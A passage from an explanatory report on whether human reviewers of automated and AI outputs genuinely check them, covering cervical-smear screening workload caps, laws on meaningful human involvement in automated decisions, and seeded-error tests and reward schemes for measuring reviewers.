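Elsheikh estimates that handling a slide and using the computer take 91 seconds. At 200 slides a day, the top of this range, that leaves 53 seconds per slide to look at 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

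The weights make sense in principle because a suspicious slide takes longer to read. But it also uses three times as much of the day's allowance as a normal-looking one, so a laboratory working at the cap screens more slides if its staff find fewer of them suspicious. Some people in the field told Paxton's interviewees that a slide needing both steps should count as 1, since the first look helps with the second. That would reduce the penalty for suspicion but allow less time for the slides that need it most.

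### What happened when screeners sped up

*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested the effect of speed on three cytotechnologists at an Indianapolis laboratory. They had 2.5 to 18.5 years of experience and read 9,667 smears with the ThinPrep machine over eight weeks. They worked at their usual pace for the first three weeks and as fast as they felt was safe for the next three. In the last two weeks, the researchers asked each of them for about 15% more than that, while stressing that this was not a quota. Colleagues outside the study re-screened every slide.

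| | Usual pace | As fast as felt safe | About 15% faster again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slides per day | 88 | 103 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full review | 25% | 21% | 20% |
| Slides called abnormal | 10.4% | 9.2% | 8.6% |

The paper gives 8.3% for the last figure in this table, but its totals don't agree with one another. One of the paper's tables lists 300 abnormal slides out of 3,107, which would be 9.7%, not clearly different from the starting rate. The three individuals' counts add up to 267, or 8.6%, and match their separate percentages, so 8.6% is probably right. A fall to 8.6% would happen by chance about one time in 60, though the paper's test makes the result look more certain.

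The re-screening suggests that the last batch of slides did not contain less disease. The second readers found 11 missed abnormalities from the first phase and 21 from the last. These numbers are too small to be conclusive by themselves. Elsheikh and colleagues triple them to allow for errors that the second readers also missed, and the difference becomes statistically significant, but tripling the counts doesn't add any evidence.

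Most of the decline was in slides with atypical cells, a borderline category that often turns out to be harmless. Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cervical cancer, and the laboratory tested these borderline cases for it. Depending on which of the paper's totals is right, borderline findings with HPV fell by about a tenth or not at all, while those without it fell by a third or more. Many of the lost findings may have been false alarms. High-grade abnormalities, the most dangerous kind in the study, fell from 0.9% to 0.7% of slides, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study is good evidence that faster screeners became less suspicious, but weaker evidence about how many women this would harm.

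The fastest pace was also legal, though almost exactly at the federal limit. When a fifth of slides get a full review, 118 slides count as about 83 toward the limit. The three were screening for 6.7 hours a day by then, and the limit for that many hours is 84.

In interviews afterwards, the cytotechnologists said they had set themselves a quota even though nobody had imposed one, and two had used timers. They ignored subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide, and stopped discussing difficult cases with colleagues because it took too long. They had come to see their main task as getting through slides and thought less about patients, which made them feel guilty. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts this shift of effort from checking to output, and it happened here without any reported bonus or penalty.

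The three screeners also seem to have been unreliable judges of a safe speed. The fastest called 11.7% of slides abnormal at the usual pace but only 8.2% in the second phase, when they were told to work no faster than felt safe.

Another group repeated the design with three different cytotechnologists and the competing machine. Elsheikh reported in 2012 that their workload rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, the share of slides reviewed in full halved from 38% to 19%, and the share called abnormal fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two studies together cover only six people for six to eight weeks. All six might have adapted with more time, and neither study had a comparison group that kept to its usual pace. The Indianapolis staff also knew that colleagues would re-screen everything, which may have made them less careful.

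A laboratory experiment supports the idea that time pressure was the cause. In *The impact of speed and bias on the cognitive processes*, Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues (2018) asked 37 students and 19 pathologists to identify cancerous blood cells in single images, giving them either one second or five to answer. With one second, both groups were less cautious, making decisions on less evidence. The pathologists were generally better at telling the cells apart, but their training didn't prevent this effect.

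The pathologist Andrew Renshaw, who also worked on the Indianapolis study, compared published results across laboratories. Elsheikh's 2015 article summarises the comparison, which counted each slide as one whether or not it got a full review. Below 60 slides a day, workload made no difference to accuracy. Between 60 and 103, the machine consistently helped people find high-grade abnormalities, and above 103 that benefit disappeared. The exact boundaries deserve little weight, because laboratories differ in their staff and patients as well as their speed. But the pattern suggests that a machine can improve review if people spend some of the time it saves examining slides more carefully.

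Renshaw and Elsheikh also proposed adjusting workload for how often slides are abnormal, by multiplying the number of slides screened per day by the share with abnormal cells. In their model, accuracy with the ThinPrep machine began to fall when this product reached about 7, which is 70 slides a day where 10% are abnormal, or 140 where 5% are. The adjustment accounts for the extra time abnormal slides take, but it would permit 350 slides a day where 2% are abnormal, which is plainly too many. Birdsong notes that nobody had tested the measure at very high workloads. HPV vaccination is also making disease rarer, and Birdsong notes that people may become worse at spotting disease as it gets rarer.

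### The recommendation of 70 a day

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended that a laboratory's average workload on these machines not exceed 70 counted slides per cytotechnologist per day. Seventy counted slides equal 100 actual slides if 20% need full review. The task force also recommended at most seven hours of screening a day, with proper breaks. Several professional societies endorsed the recommendations.

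Seventy is an average for the whole laboratory, so a fast screener can read more if others read fewer. A separate recommendation sets a minimum for full reviews of 15% of slides or twice the laboratory's abnormal rate, whichever is higher. This targets the shortcut that the Indianapolis staff took. They could in theory meet the minimum by giving random slides a second look, but that would take time and could still reveal an abnormality.

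The federal advisory committee considered the recommendation in 2012 but didn't endorse a number, and the federal cap stayed at 100. The committee asked for standard criteria for setting each person's limit, to discourage laboratories from using the maximum as a productivity expectation.

### AI-based screening and New York's proposal

The newest systems let people check smears without handling the glass slides. Hologic, which makes the ThinPrep machine, also sells the Genius Digital Diagnostics System, which the FDA cleared in 2024. The system photographs the slide, and an AI model selects the cells most likely to matter and displays them in a gallery on a screen.

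In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy* (Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues, 2025), laboratory staff read 1,500 cases with both systems, at least two weeks apart. Average review time fell from 138 seconds on the older machine to 70 with the gallery. With the gallery, readers flagged 74 of the 87 cases that the laboratory had originally called abnormal, compared with 66 on the older machine, though the difference could be due to chance. They also called more of the originally negative cases abnormal. Some of those may have been false alarms and others disease that the laboratory had missed, but the study had no biopsies to tell them apart.

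The same Dallas laboratory then adopted the system for routine work. Weatherhead, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time*, found that the average rose from 74.5 to 94.7 cases per cytotechnologist per day, while borderline or worse findings rose from 4.9% to 6.4% of cases. This is encouraging, because in Indianapolis extra speed came with fewer findings. But the study compares fast work on a new system with slower work on an old one, so it can't show how much more the same people would find if they used the AI gallery at a slower pace. A regulator needs to know that to set a cap. Hologic employees were among the researchers on both studies.

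A trial in China also suggests that AI can improve both speed and accuracy. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) describes four non-expert readers who examined slides from 1,920 women with and without AI help. They worked faster with AI and detected 85.7% of abnormal cases, compared with 71.3% without it.

Weatherhead and colleagues tracked eight Dallas cytotechnologists individually, and six of them averaged more than 100 cases a day on the new system. That is within the federal cap of 100 slides a day only if many of those cases count as less than one slide. The regulation requires laboratories to follow the manufacturer's instructions for automated devices, but neither Dallas study reports how much a digital case counts toward the cap. If each counted as half a slide, a person could read 200 a day. At 65 seconds a case, the cytotechnologists'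 average in the 2025 experiment, that would take 3.6 hours. Employers would then have good reason to push for digital cases to count for even less, and the actual workload could double again without any change to the cap.

New York has its own, stricter cap of 80 cervical slides a day. In August 2026 the state proposed raising it to 100 (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). A laboratory director can now let a screener read up to 96 slides a day, based on experience, documented accuracy and test results, but must notify the state. The proposal deletes that exception because the general limit would be higher, so a screener could go from 80 to 100 without the special approval now needed to exceed 80. Directors would still have to set personal limits and reassess them every six months, or every three months during a screener's first year on a semi-automated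 device. The change seems hard to justify on the evidence about speed, unless New York's laboratories are struggling to keep up.

### What a cap costs

Some laboratories are short of staff. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of cytologists taking a national proficiency test fell by 38% between 2005 and 2022. A laboratory with 1,000 counted slides a day needs ten people at a limit of 100 each, but 15 at a limit of 70. If it can't hire five more, it falls 300 slides behind every day. The federal committee accepted that a lower limit might improve quality but warned of longer waits, higher costs and reduced access to testing.

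For most women, waiting another week for a result is much less harmful than a false negative that goes uncorrected for years. The balance changes if delays or higher prices lead some women to skip the test. A lower cap might also affect fewer laboratories than these figures suggest. In a 2010 survey that Elsheikh presented, every hospital laboratory averaged 100 real slides or fewer per person. Most of the large commercial laboratories, where a lower cap would probably matter most, didn't take part.

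A single cap also doesn't account for differences between screeners. At their usual pace, the fastest of the three Indianapolis cytotechnologists read 98 slides a day and called the largest share abnormal, while the one who called the smallest share abnormal read 87. Three people are too few to establish a rule, but a fast pace may be harmless for people who naturally work that way, even if rushing them is harmful. Some laboratory directors told Paxton's interviewees that certain screeners do better at higher speeds because they get into a rhythm.

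Personal limits are supposed to solve this problem, but Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of cytotechnologists had theirs set at the maximum. An FDA official proposed weighting slides by each person's speed over the previous few weeks (Gutierrez, 2016, *Cytology Workload Issues*). This would give a higher allowance to naturally quick readers and to anyone who rushed for a month, although the proposal could limit the effect of rushing by keeping everyone's weights within a normal range.

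Accuracy is a better basis for a personal limit than speed, but the required re-screening provides little data on each person's accuracy. Someone who reads 80 slides a day for six months reports about 8,600 negatives, and colleagues re-examine about 860 of them. At the rate second readers found errors in Indianapolis when people worked at their usual pace, they would find about four mistakes. If the person's error rate doubled, they would find about eight, and a supervisor could easily attribute the difference to bad luck. Re-screening a larger share would help but would require more staff, whereas mixing in slides with known abnormalities would produce more errors to count for the same amount of work.

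## How laws decide whether a human was really involved

The Pap smear law could set a numeric cap because it covers one job. General laws on automated decisions cover lending, hiring, housing and much else, and they set no number. They use words such as "meaningful", which regulators and courts apply to particular workplaces.

Most of these laws place extra duties on an organisation when a computer alone makes an important decision about someone, but not when a person plays a real part in it. An employer can therefore avoid the duties by adding a reviewer, which is a good reason to be suspicious of reviewers who do very little. The EU's AI Act instead requires human oversight of certain systems, whoever makes the final decision.

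### The European rule against token gestures

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing that affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's summary, lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented.

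Under European regulators' guidelines, an employer can't escape Article 22 with one human click, though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. The guidelines, which the Spanish data protection agency (AEPD) sets out in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, require oversight to be meaningful, "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

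The guidelines cover a reviewer's authority, skill and information, but not the time available for each case or what happens to a reviewer who disagrees. They add that a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without actually influencing the result. This could apply to a reviewer who has full formal authority but no time to use it, if someone can show how that reviewer works.

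### Uber's risk team and the burden of proof

Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. It said that a specialist team had investigated and that two employees had to agree before an account was closed. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the human involvement to be much more than a purely symbolic act. Uber hadn't made clear what qualifications and knowledge the employees had, and the drivers hadn't had a chance to give their side.

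Those reasons concern skill and information. The ruling didn't depend on how many cases each employee handled or whether Uber judged employees by how often they agreed with the software. But the court expected Uber to substantiate its claim about human involvement, which could matter a great deal for throughput targets. An employer will struggle to prove genuine review if its own log shows two minutes per case.

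This was one Dutch court's view of one company's evidence. A company with the same process but better records might have won.

### SCHUFA and the score that became the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice considered a case where the reviewer worked for a different company. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender refused an applicant a loan, SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in outline, but kept the details secret. It argued that the lender had made the decision and that SCHUFA had only helped to prepare it. The court disagreed, in roughly these steps:

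1. "Decision" has a broad meaning in Article 22 and can include calculating a score.
2. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically.
3. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led the lender to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score itself therefore had a significant effect on the applicant.
4. If only the lender's refusal counted, the applicant could get an explanation from nobody. The lender didn't know how the score worked, and SCHUFA, which did, would owe no explanation.

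The court concluded that a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions*, from Hogan Lovells, calls this a broad interpretation of Article 22.

The SCHUFA test does not check for any of the five things a reviewer needs. It measures how closely outcomes follow the score, so it can expose nominal review without any evidence about the reviewers. But it has the same weakness as Claude Code's approval rate, because careful reviewers will also follow a very accurate score almost every time. The fourth step also depends on a gap that arises when one company produces the score and another uses it. A bank that runs its own model has the information an applicant would need, and it is unsettled whether courts will apply the same reasoning there.

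### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the British version of Article 22 and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, ministers may specify which cases count as meaningful involvement and which don't. They could use this power to exclude reviews done under an impossible quota, or to accept a signature alone.

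The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be enough to keep decisions out of that category. Parliament was evidently able to write a test that requires only formal power, which suggests that "meaningful" requires more.

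The Act also makes failing the test matter less. An organisation may now let a computer make most significant decisions alone if it tells people about them and lets them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the test in March 2026. According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), reviewers should have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. They must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks aren't enough. The guidance covers when the review happens but not how long it should take. The ICO closed its consultation in May, and the guidance will inform a statutory code of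 practice, according to its *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

The ICO came closer to addressing workload when it examined recruitment. Most employers told it that the rules on automated decisions didn't apply to them because their hiring managers were involved. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that the evidence indicated otherwise. In its case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager can see every applicant's answers and has been trained to review every score, but concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated.

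That manager had authority, training and information, and still failed the test. The test applies to each applicant separately, so the same manager can be meaningfully involved in one decision and not in the next. The ICO links the problem to high volumes of applications and expects employers to guard against this, but it sets no limit on volume.

ICO's *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?*, written earlier under the old Article 22, is the only text here that deals directly with incentives. It says reviewers must be "confident that they will not be penalised" for overriding the system, and that policies and training can't create this confidence without a supportive culture. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The criteria listed in the regulator's 2026 draft don't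 include protection from penalties. The draft calls its list non-exhaustive, so a regulator could still consider penalties, but employers are more likely to act on a listed criterion.

Human review can also be required where the rules on automated decisions don't apply. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026) notes that it is a compliance task under wider data protection law and should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". LOTI, which works on technology with London's local councils, produced the report with Shoosmiths, the law firm that offered its staff a bonus for a million AI prompts.

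### California's three conditions

California's privacy agency, the CPPA, first proposed to regulate technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. In May 2025 it narrowed this to technology that "substantially replaces" them, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. According to the law firm Kegler Brown's summary, human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret and use the output, and who analyses it along with any other relevant information. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* explains that the reviewer also needs authority to make or change the decision. None of these conditions covers the reviewer's time or incentives.

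The agency wrote that the narrower definition would be simpler for businesses and fit better with other jurisdictions' laws, and that it might revisit it later. It also deleted wording from its risk-assessment rules about evaluating the need for human involvement. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions, according to the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

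Greenlining (2025), a Californian advocacy group, objected that under the new wording any process with "the bare minimum of human involvement" counts as free from risk. This is slightly unfair, since under the final text a person who clicks without analysing anything fails the second condition. But the business decides whether its reviewers meet the conditions, and if it thinks they do, these rules don't require it to tell the people affected that it uses the technology.

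New York City's hiring law shows how hard such a rule is to enforce. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's discretion. CDT (2025), a digital-rights group, told the Californian agency that this makes compliance hard to verify. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law, used no such tools, or decided that their managers kept enough discretion to be exempt.

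### Oversight as a duty in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

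Neither duty applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed fields, including hiring and assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

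"Support" could reasonably include enough time. Gaube and colleagues count available time among the organisational factors that make oversight effective, alongside staff skills and system design. But Article 26 also preserves an organisation's freedom to arrange its own resources when implementing oversight. A bank could therefore argue that it is free to set its own daily targets, and courts can't settle the question until the duties begin.

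This table shows which of a reviewer's needs each set of rules or guidance expressly covers.

| Rules or guidance | Authority | Skill | Time per case | Information | Incentives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, with EU guidelines | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| UK Act, with the ICO's 2026 draft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ICO's earlier guidance on AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
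| California's regulations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Perhaps, as "support" | Yes | No |

### A loan officer with 80 files a day

Suppose a loan officer receives a model's recommendation on each application and may overrule any of them. The bank requires 80 decisions a day, and a written explanation only when the officer disagrees with the model. In a seven-hour day, that leaves five and a quarter minutes per file. If checking an applicant's payslips and bank statements properly takes 12 minutes, the officer could check 35 files a day, less than half the target.

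If an explanation takes ten minutes to write, each disagreement takes as long as reviewing about two files. An officer who disagrees eight times a day has four and a quarter minutes left to read each file, and one who disagrees 20 times has two and three quarters. The bank has no conformity target, but its paperwork makes agreeing quicker than disagreeing, as Sterz and colleagues warned.

The officer has full authority, good training and access to every file, and so on paper meets most of the conditions in all these laws. The outcome depends on what the officer reads. Under the UK draft, if the officer studies borderline applications but accepts the clear refusals without studying them, those refusals are solely automated, as with the hiring manager's red candidates. In California, the officer would fail the condition about analysing relevant information, but the rules often wouldn't apply.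 The state's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, which includes most data from consumer loan applications.

In the EU, a refused applicant could use the bank's target as evidence. Under the approach in the Uber case, the bank would have to explain how anyone reviews a file in five minutes when it takes 12. It might have a good answer, for example that half the files are simple renewals. If the score came from an outside bureau, the applicant could also cite SCHUFA. If the model recommends 100 refusals a week and the officer reverses one, a court could well find that the bank draws strongly on the score.

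All these laws can therefore apply to a throughput target, but only indirectly, when it results in the officer not reading what they are supposed to review. To establish that, someone first has to find out how long a proper check takes and what the officer does, and the bank holds most of that evidence.

These laws are harder to apply to a conformity target. Suppose the bank cuts the workload to 30 files a day but marks officers down if they depart from the model in more than 2% of cases. The officer now has time to read every file carefully, but can correct only 12 of the month's 600 files without penalty, however many mistakes the model makes.

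This officer satisfies California's three conditions and probably the UK draft's criteria. The arrangement clearly fails only under the ICO's earlier guidance. A judge could reasonably hold under any of these laws that an employee who is punished for using authority doesn't really have it, but neither the Uber nor the SCHUFA ruling decided that point. An applicant would also have to find out that the target existed, which may require a court order for pay and disciplinary records, like the one issued against UnitedHealth.

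Regulators could close much of this gap by adding two criteria to their guidance: enough time for the check, and no penalty for justified disagreement. The second would mostly restore what the ICO has already written. Its earlier guidance also recommends training reviewers to explain why they accept an output as well as why they reject one. Explaining both would remove the loan officer's incentive to agree. But even at one minute each, the explanations would take more than an hour a day, and without a lower target the officer would soon be pasting in stock phrases.

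### The case for judging results

Better criteria may not be enough if people are bad at reviewing algorithms' outputs. Ben Green, a technology policy scholar, makes this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and drew on experiments showing that people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. Reviewers let errors through and sometimes override correct outputs. Green concludes that these policies can do harm by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by pointing to the human reviewer, and blame that reviewer when something goes wrong.

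Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan. In the loan officer's case, the bank would have to compare decisions made with the officer's review against the model's decisions alone. If the review changed nothing or made the decisions worse, the bank couldn't offer it as a safeguard, however much authority the officer had. In Anthropic's test of command approvals, people had full authority to refuse commands but refused only 13.6% of the dangerous ones.

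Opponents of the UK reform replied to this kind of argument in a briefing published by UK Parliament while the bill was before it. The briefing concedes that a human in the loop is "not a panacea" but says that it currently works as a safety net. It also says the Department for Work and Pensions cites human involvement as a key safeguard in detecting benefit fraud. That example supports Green at least as much as it supports the briefing, because citing a safeguard is how an institution legitimises a system, and the citation doesn't show that the safeguard catches errors.

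The briefing's underlying worry is sounder, because a government can accept Green's criticism of human review without adopting the higher standard Green wants institutions to meet before they automate. The UK Act made fully automated decisions easier without requiring the evidence Green proposes. Even a weak human check may be worth keeping if the alternative is no check.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) offer a different reply in *Humans in the Loop*, pointing out that people in automated systems have roles besides correcting errors, such as treating the person affected with dignity and being answerable for the result. The loan officer might never improve the bank's accuracy, yet a refused applicant could still value an explanation from somebody able to listen. This is a good reason to offer applicants a conversation, but it does little to justify clicking through 80 unread files, since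 a hurried click gives them neither dignity nor anyone who can explain the refusal.

Under the UK's new rules, the bank could automate the initial decisions, tell applicants so, and have the officer hear every challenge. If four people a day contested a refusal and each case took half an hour, proper review would take the officer two hours a day. But people who didn't realise the model had made a mistake would get no review. In health insurance, few patients appeal denials even when most appeals succeed.

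Judging results is also difficult in lending because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It learns which approved borrowers default, often years later, but repayment data can't show when an officer wrongly upheld a refusal. The bank could approve a small random share of the applicants whom the model would reject and see how many repay, but it would have to accept some losses.

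## Measuring and rewarding real checks

Most employers could find out how many errors their reviewers catch, though a bank may never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Few of the figures employers already collect measure how many errors are caught. Override rates and review times are easy to get from software logs. Re-checking a sample or planting errors takes staff time but gives much better evidence.

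### What each measure can show

The override rate is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject. A low rate is ambiguous, as with Claude Code's approval prompts, and a high rate can mislead too. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave some professional recruiters an AI system that assessed 85% of job applicants correctly. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated that these recruiters were right only about 74% of the time. For their accuracy to fall that far below the AI's, they must have overridden it in at least a tenth of cases and been wrong more often than right when they did. A manager who looked only at the override rate might have mistaken these overrides for good independent judgment.

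Time per item is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a reviewer who has a file open for ten minutes may not be reading it. Dell'Acqua's software recorded more informative data by hiding each section of a résumé until the recruiter clicked on it, so the log showed which evidence each recruiter had opened. A bank could similarly log whether a loan officer opened the payslips. But if it rewarded staff for opening them, they would soon learn to click without reading.

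A second person can review a random sample of the items again, ideally without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This measures how reviewers handle real errors in their natural proportions. But, as with re-screened Pap smears, it usually finds too few errors to judge any one reviewer.

An employer can get around this shortage by seeding known errors among the real items, counting how many the reviewer catches, and removing the rest before they do any harm. The result applies only to errors like the seeded ones. If the employer seeds misspelled names but the AI actually tends to leave out paragraphs, a high score means very little. A small second review can guard against this by showing which kinds of error reviewers miss in practice.

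### A test with 20 seeded errors

An employer plants 20 known errors among 1,000 items, and the reviewer catches 12. The detection rate $d$ is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. Its standard error, which measures how much the rate would vary by chance if the employer repeated the test, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

Here $n$ is the number of seeded errors, so the other 980 items don't make the estimate more precise. The Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 78% for this reviewer's catch rate. A colleague who catches 15 of the 20 isn't clearly better. To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, the employer would need about 370 seeded errors, which means 18,500 items at one seeded error per 50 items.

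Twenty seeded errors are enough to show that a reviewer's detection rate has collapsed, because someone who catches only 2 of them has a true rate of at most about 30%. If 20 reviewers each get 20 seeded errors, the total is 400, which is enough to judge a department.

The test can also give a rough count of the real errors the reviewer missed. Suppose the reviewer found 30 real errors among the other 980 items. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same 60% rate, there were about 50 in total, and the reviewer missed about 20. The two ends of the confidence interval give a range of 8 to 48 missed errors. The number could be higher still if the planted errors were easier to spot than the real ones.

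A reviewer who rejected all 1,000 items would score 20 out of 20. The employer therefore also has to count how many good items the reviewer rejects, especially if anyone's pay depends on the score.

### False threats in airport baggage

Airports have used seeded errors for years, in a system called threat image projection. The software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was one of the stored images. If so, the screener has to examine the bag again without the stored image.

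Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied nearly 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The software added them to 2.9% of bags. To find out how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones, the researchers measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7 is conventionally enough for a first indication, but the recommended minimum is 0.8 for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining.

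In the first six months, it took 93 images per screener to reach 0.7. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted the airport's data well, predicts the reliability $r_k$ of a test $k$ times as long as one with reliability $r$:

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

For 20 images, $k$ is 20/93 and the predicted reliability is about 0.33. If other reviewers differ from one another about as much as these screeners did, two thirds of the variation in their scores on a 20-error test would be luck. Bonuses or warnings based on those scores would mostly reflect luck too. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took 214 images on average over the four years. Screeners saw about 345 every six months, so most of them passed that number, but a reviewer who gets 20 seeded errors per 1,000 items would have to review 10,700 items to see that many.

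The test also became less informative as scores rose. Once the average screener caught more than about 90% of the images, the best screeners had little room to stand out, and by the last six months it took 189 images to reach a reliability of 0.7. Screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, at least a tenth of which the airport replaced each year. The data can't separate these explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images first.

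Screeners who scored higher on the projected images were also better at finding real objects. The airport regularly sent people through security with prohibited items, and screeners found 79% of them in the 1,184 tests analysed. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher had about 46% better odds of finding the item, which means a detection rate of about 85% rather than 79%. This is good evidence that scores on seeded errors reflect real detection ability, though it comes from one airport and the system didn't record false alarms.

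Screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real objects. This may be partly because the images looked fake: Buser and colleagues cite earlier research in which screeners judged about a third of such images unrealistic. A seeded-error score is therefore safer for comparing people or years than for estimating how many real errors get through.

Seeding may also improve checking, because people are worse at noticing things that rarely appear and planted images make threats less rare. But a screener who learns that a bag contains no projected image may wrongly relax about what else is in it. The same could happen to a claims reviewer who starts to see the job as finding what the employer planted.

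### Why the reward has to grow

Let $c$ be what it costs a reviewer, in time and effort, to check one item. Let $p$ be the probability that the item contains an error and $b$ the reward for finding one. If checking always reveals the error, it pays only when

$$pb \ge c, \quad \text{or} \quad b \ge \frac{c}{p}$$

If a check takes five minutes and the reviewer values that time at $24 an hour, $c$ is $2. Suppose the employer seeds errors into a share $s$ of the items and rewards reviewers for finding them too. The chance that an item contains a real or seeded error becomes $s + (1-s)p$. The last column of the table sets $s$ to 2%.

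| Items with a real error | Smallest reward per error without seeding | Smallest reward per error with seeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $20 | $17 |
| 1% | $200 | $67 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $95 |

Without seeding, the necessary reward grows tenfold each time errors become ten times rarer, but seeding keeps it at or below $c/s$, here $100, however good the AI becomes. If checks find only 60% of errors, every figure in the table has to be two thirds higher.

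In every case in the table, with or without seeding, the employer pays an average of about $2,000 per 1,000 items, or $2 per check. Seeding splits that money into smaller, more frequent payments. With one real error in 1,000 items, the reviewer earns $95 about 21 times instead of checking about 1,000 items for a single $2,000 prize. Most people prefer the steadier income and would want extra pay to accept the gamble. Seeded errors are also easy to verify because the employer already knows the answers.

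Paying for correct results is far more expensive than paying for errors found. Suppose the employer pays $R$ for every item that is right. A reviewer who checks earns $R - c$ per item, while one who approves everything unread earns $(1-p)R$ on average, because the AI is usually right. Checking pays only if $pR \ge c$. This is the same condition as before, but the employer now pays the reward on every item. With errors in 1% of items, $R$ has to be $200, and 1,000 items cost $200,000 instead of $2,000.

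Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying AI, by relying on it entirely and accepting some failures, or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when careful people working with the best AI would produce the best results.

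*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* extends the argument to other ways of paying for accuracy. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items and workers don't mind risk, the cost of sustaining a given level of effort grows at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the error rate. More complicated schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect batch, can't escape the problem entirely, but for workers who don't mind risk, their proven minimum cost grows only with the logarithm of $1/p$. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, $1/p$ rises a hundredfold, while its logarithm only triples. Real schemes may cost more than this minimum.

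The paper's remedy is to pay reviewers a bonus only for catching seeded errors, which sustains their effort at a finite cost however accurate the AI is. It suggests making these errors by either altering correct AI outputs or reusing real AI mistakes that somebody caught in the past. Altering outputs is easy to do in bulk but may produce mistakes unlike the AI's own. Real mistakes are harder to recognise as plants, but the employer needs a stock of them. The workers in the paper's experiments were simulated and always responded rationally to the bonus, so how real reviewers would respond is still untested.

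### Recruiters with better and worse AI

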